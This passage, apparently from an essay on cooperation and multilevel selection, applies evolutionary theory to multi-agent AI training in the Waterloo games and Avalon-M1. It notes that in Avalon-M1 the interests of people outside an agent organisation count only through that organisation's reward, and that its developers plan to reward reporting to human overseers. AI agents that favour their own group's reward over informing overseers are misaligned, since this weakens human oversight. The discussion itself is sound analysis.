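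The second half of the argument does not follow from the first. The condition explains sacrifice for one's own group, and the small groups and low migration that favour such sacrifice also increase deaths from war in the simulation. The theory by Charles Efferson and colleagues (2024), which Tonini and Galke set out to test, also explains cooperation inside groups, by combining repeated interaction with competition between groups.

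For cooperation to spread further, groups must be able to succeed by producing more rather than by defeating others, and they must gain from dealing with each other. The Waterloo games meet both conditions because their teams are not direct rivals and mutual help between teams raises everyone's reward. Even there, agents in teams of six did not help outsiders at b = 2. The teams did not reproduce or replace one another, so cooperation spread through learning, and the results are not evidence for multilevel selection.

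Avalon-M1's training comes closer to selection between groups. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool, because training reinforces the behaviour of successful organisations. Every member of an organisation receives the same credit, so there is no selection within it and an agent cannot gain by free-riding on its colleagues. Outsiders' interests still count only if they affect the organisation's reward. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward external reporting in future training, which would make informing human overseers part of an organisation's success.
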